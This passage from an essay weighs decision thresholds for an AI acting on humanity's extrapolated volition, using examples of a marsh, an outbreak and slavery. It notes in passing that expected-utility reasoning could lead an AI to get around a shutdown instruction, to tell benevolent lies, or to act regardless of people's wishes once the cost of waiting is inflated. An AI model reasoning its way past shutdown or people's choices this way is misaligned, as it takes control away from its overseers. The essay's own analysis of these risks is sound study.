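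The worst-case rule's excess caution does little harm when an act is irreversible and the alternative has little downside. In an emergency, that caution may lead to deaths, and minimax regret is easier to defend if there is at least some evidence about p.

### A fixed floor

These rules all let a large enough benefit outweigh any harm. If someone convinced the AI that B was 1,000 while H stayed at 9, the threshold would fall below 0.01. The same problem affects the off switch. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* points out that if getting around a shutdown instruction has higher expected utility, the standard theory requires the robot to do it. An AI that weighs declining like any other option may therefore persuade itself to act.

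The fixed floor in *Position* rules out such trades. The AI's objective is competence, which means solving the user's real problem, and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness constrain how it may do so. Refusing satisfies every constraint but achieves nothing, so the AI should refuse only when no permitted action would work.

The threshold rule and the floor differ most clearly on a benevolent lie. A doctor who overstates their confidence in a treatment can make patients more likely to stick to it, so an AI that cared only about outcomes would learn to exaggerate. Suppose the patient would endorse the exaggeration in 99 per cent of runs. With B = 1 and H = 9, the threshold rule allows it. Under the floor, the AI may choose what to emphasize and when to bring it up, as an honest doctor would, but it may not invent anything.

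The floor is little help with the marsh, because draining it and leaving it alone may both be honest and lawful. *Position* leaves such choices to people's differing values. An AI could use the floor to rule out some options and a threshold to decide among the rest.

The floor is less firm than the word suggests. *Position* would let a model write a persuasive sales pitch but not fabricate a customer's testimonial, and it calls the strictness of enforcement a pragmatic compromise. Constraints can also conflict. Some governments require models to endorse particular claims, and if a claim is false, no response is both honest and lawful, so developers have to obey or leave the market.

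Critics may also object that accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are one culture's priorities. *Position* replies that each can be measured against something other than people's preferences: accuracy against reality, honesty against what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness against whether authorities apply rules predictably. This reply is convincing for accuracy but weaker for lawfulness, since an authority could apply a cruel law predictably. Making these benchmarks binding is also still a value judgement.

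Yudkowsky considered something like a floor in 2004 and decided against it. He guessed that humanity's replacement for his procedure would contain a bill of rights, but he thought he would get at least three rights wrong if he wrote down ten himself. A short list leaves less room for such mistakes, which is a good reason to keep the floor low. He also thought it proper for a CEV to refuse some things even if people coherently wanted them, although he didn't say which.

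### Doing nothing is also a choice

Yudkowsky wrote that until the AI is irrevocably in motion, anyone can say no and humanity will be "no worse off than before". That is true only if nothing else is about to go wrong. He recognized this, because he also thought that after several failed tries, continuing might be better than giving up and letting humanity perish.

Stopping does more harm once people depend on the AI. If it has run the village's irrigation for ten years and shuts down during a drought, the villagers may starve. A controlled shutdown would have to include handing over the irrigation, and C should account for that handover.

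The formula allows any such cost, so it is easy to abuse. Once C reaches H, the threshold is zero or lower, and the AI acts regardless of what people want. A company in a hurry could claim that a rival was about to launch something terrible, set C to 8.5 and get a threshold of 0.05. People who would gain from launching the AI should not estimate the cost of waiting.

A smaller act can often reduce the loss from declining. During the malaria outbreak, the AI could hand out mosquito nets, which hardly anyone would oppose. If the nets prevented nearly all the harm, the loss from declining to drain the marsh would fall from 5 to perhaps 0.2. The threshold would rise from 0.4 to 0.88, and at 0.85, now below the threshold, the AI would leave the marsh alone. An AI should therefore look for a smaller act before it treats an emergency as a reason to lower its standards.

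### Does a threshold favour the status quo?

With a high threshold, the outcome can depend on how things already are. Suppose Fred would prefer dry land in 85 per cent of runs and a marsh in 15 per cent, and the AI makes a change only if 90 per cent of runs favour it. If the AI finds a marsh, it leaves a marsh, but if Fred's grandparents have already drained it, the AI leaves the land dry, even though Fred's volition is the same in both cases.

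This may be reasonable if changing the landscape is expensive, or if a marsh takes centuries to grow back. It is a bias if H is high only because change makes the AI's designers nervous. They can test for this bias by imagining that the land is already dry and estimating the harm of flooding it. If they would demand 90 per cent for that change too, but can't name a reason such as expense or slow recovery, they should lower both thresholds.

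The problem is worse when the status quo is unjust. Imagine that the village keeps slaves and that 85 per cent of runs endorse freeing them. By the standards of those runs, every year of delay is a terrible wrong, while the other runs see no cost in waiting. If the cost of declining arises only when Fred's volition would endorse the act, the threshold becomes

p > H / (B + H + C)

With B = 1, H = 9 and C = 20, the threshold is 0.3, and the AI should free the slaves. Setting C to zero because things would merely stay as they are would raise the threshold to 0.9, and the AI would leave them in slavery.

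### Who sets the costs?

That example also shows the most serious difficulty with thresholds, which is that they depend on how harmful a mistake would be, and the runs differ on whether the harm of slavery is 20 or zero. The same problem arises with the marsh. A trader might put the harm of wrongly draining it at 3, and a monk who considers it sacred might put it at 90. With B = 1 and C = 0, the trader's threshold is 0.75 and the monk's is 0.99. If they agreed that p was 0.85, they would still disagree about whether the AI should drain the marsh.

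Language-model testing has a milder form of this problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* concedes that the ideal penalty for a mistake might reflect the likely real-world harm, but calls this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. It argues that an explicit threshold makes grading objective even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. That is fine for a test, where every model faces the same rule, but in Fred's village an arbitrary number could determine whether the marsh exists.

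*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) limits how often a classifier may reject cases, without assigning penalties to errors or rejections. People could similarly allow an AI to leave at most a tenth of its questions pending. But if a fifth of the questions were unsettled, the AI would have to guess on half of those, which the 2004 rules forbid.

People don't need to agree on every figure, however. When declining does no harm, only the ratio of H to B matters, so they can debate that ratio without choosing a unit. Ratios from 9 to 19 give thresholds from 0.9 to 0.95, and an act with a probability of 0.97 passes them all. Almost anyone's figures will give a low threshold for removing poison. Cases like the marsh are difficult because reasonable figures can put the threshold either above or below the act's probability.

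An AI could take the harm figures from the extrapolated volitions, but it would then need a threshold for trusting them. The people affected could set the figures themselves, and they would have a strong reason to do so before the first run. At a p of 0.85, a harm of 5 permits draining the marsh and a harm of 6 forbids it, so anyone who already knew p could get the result they wanted by arguing over a single point.
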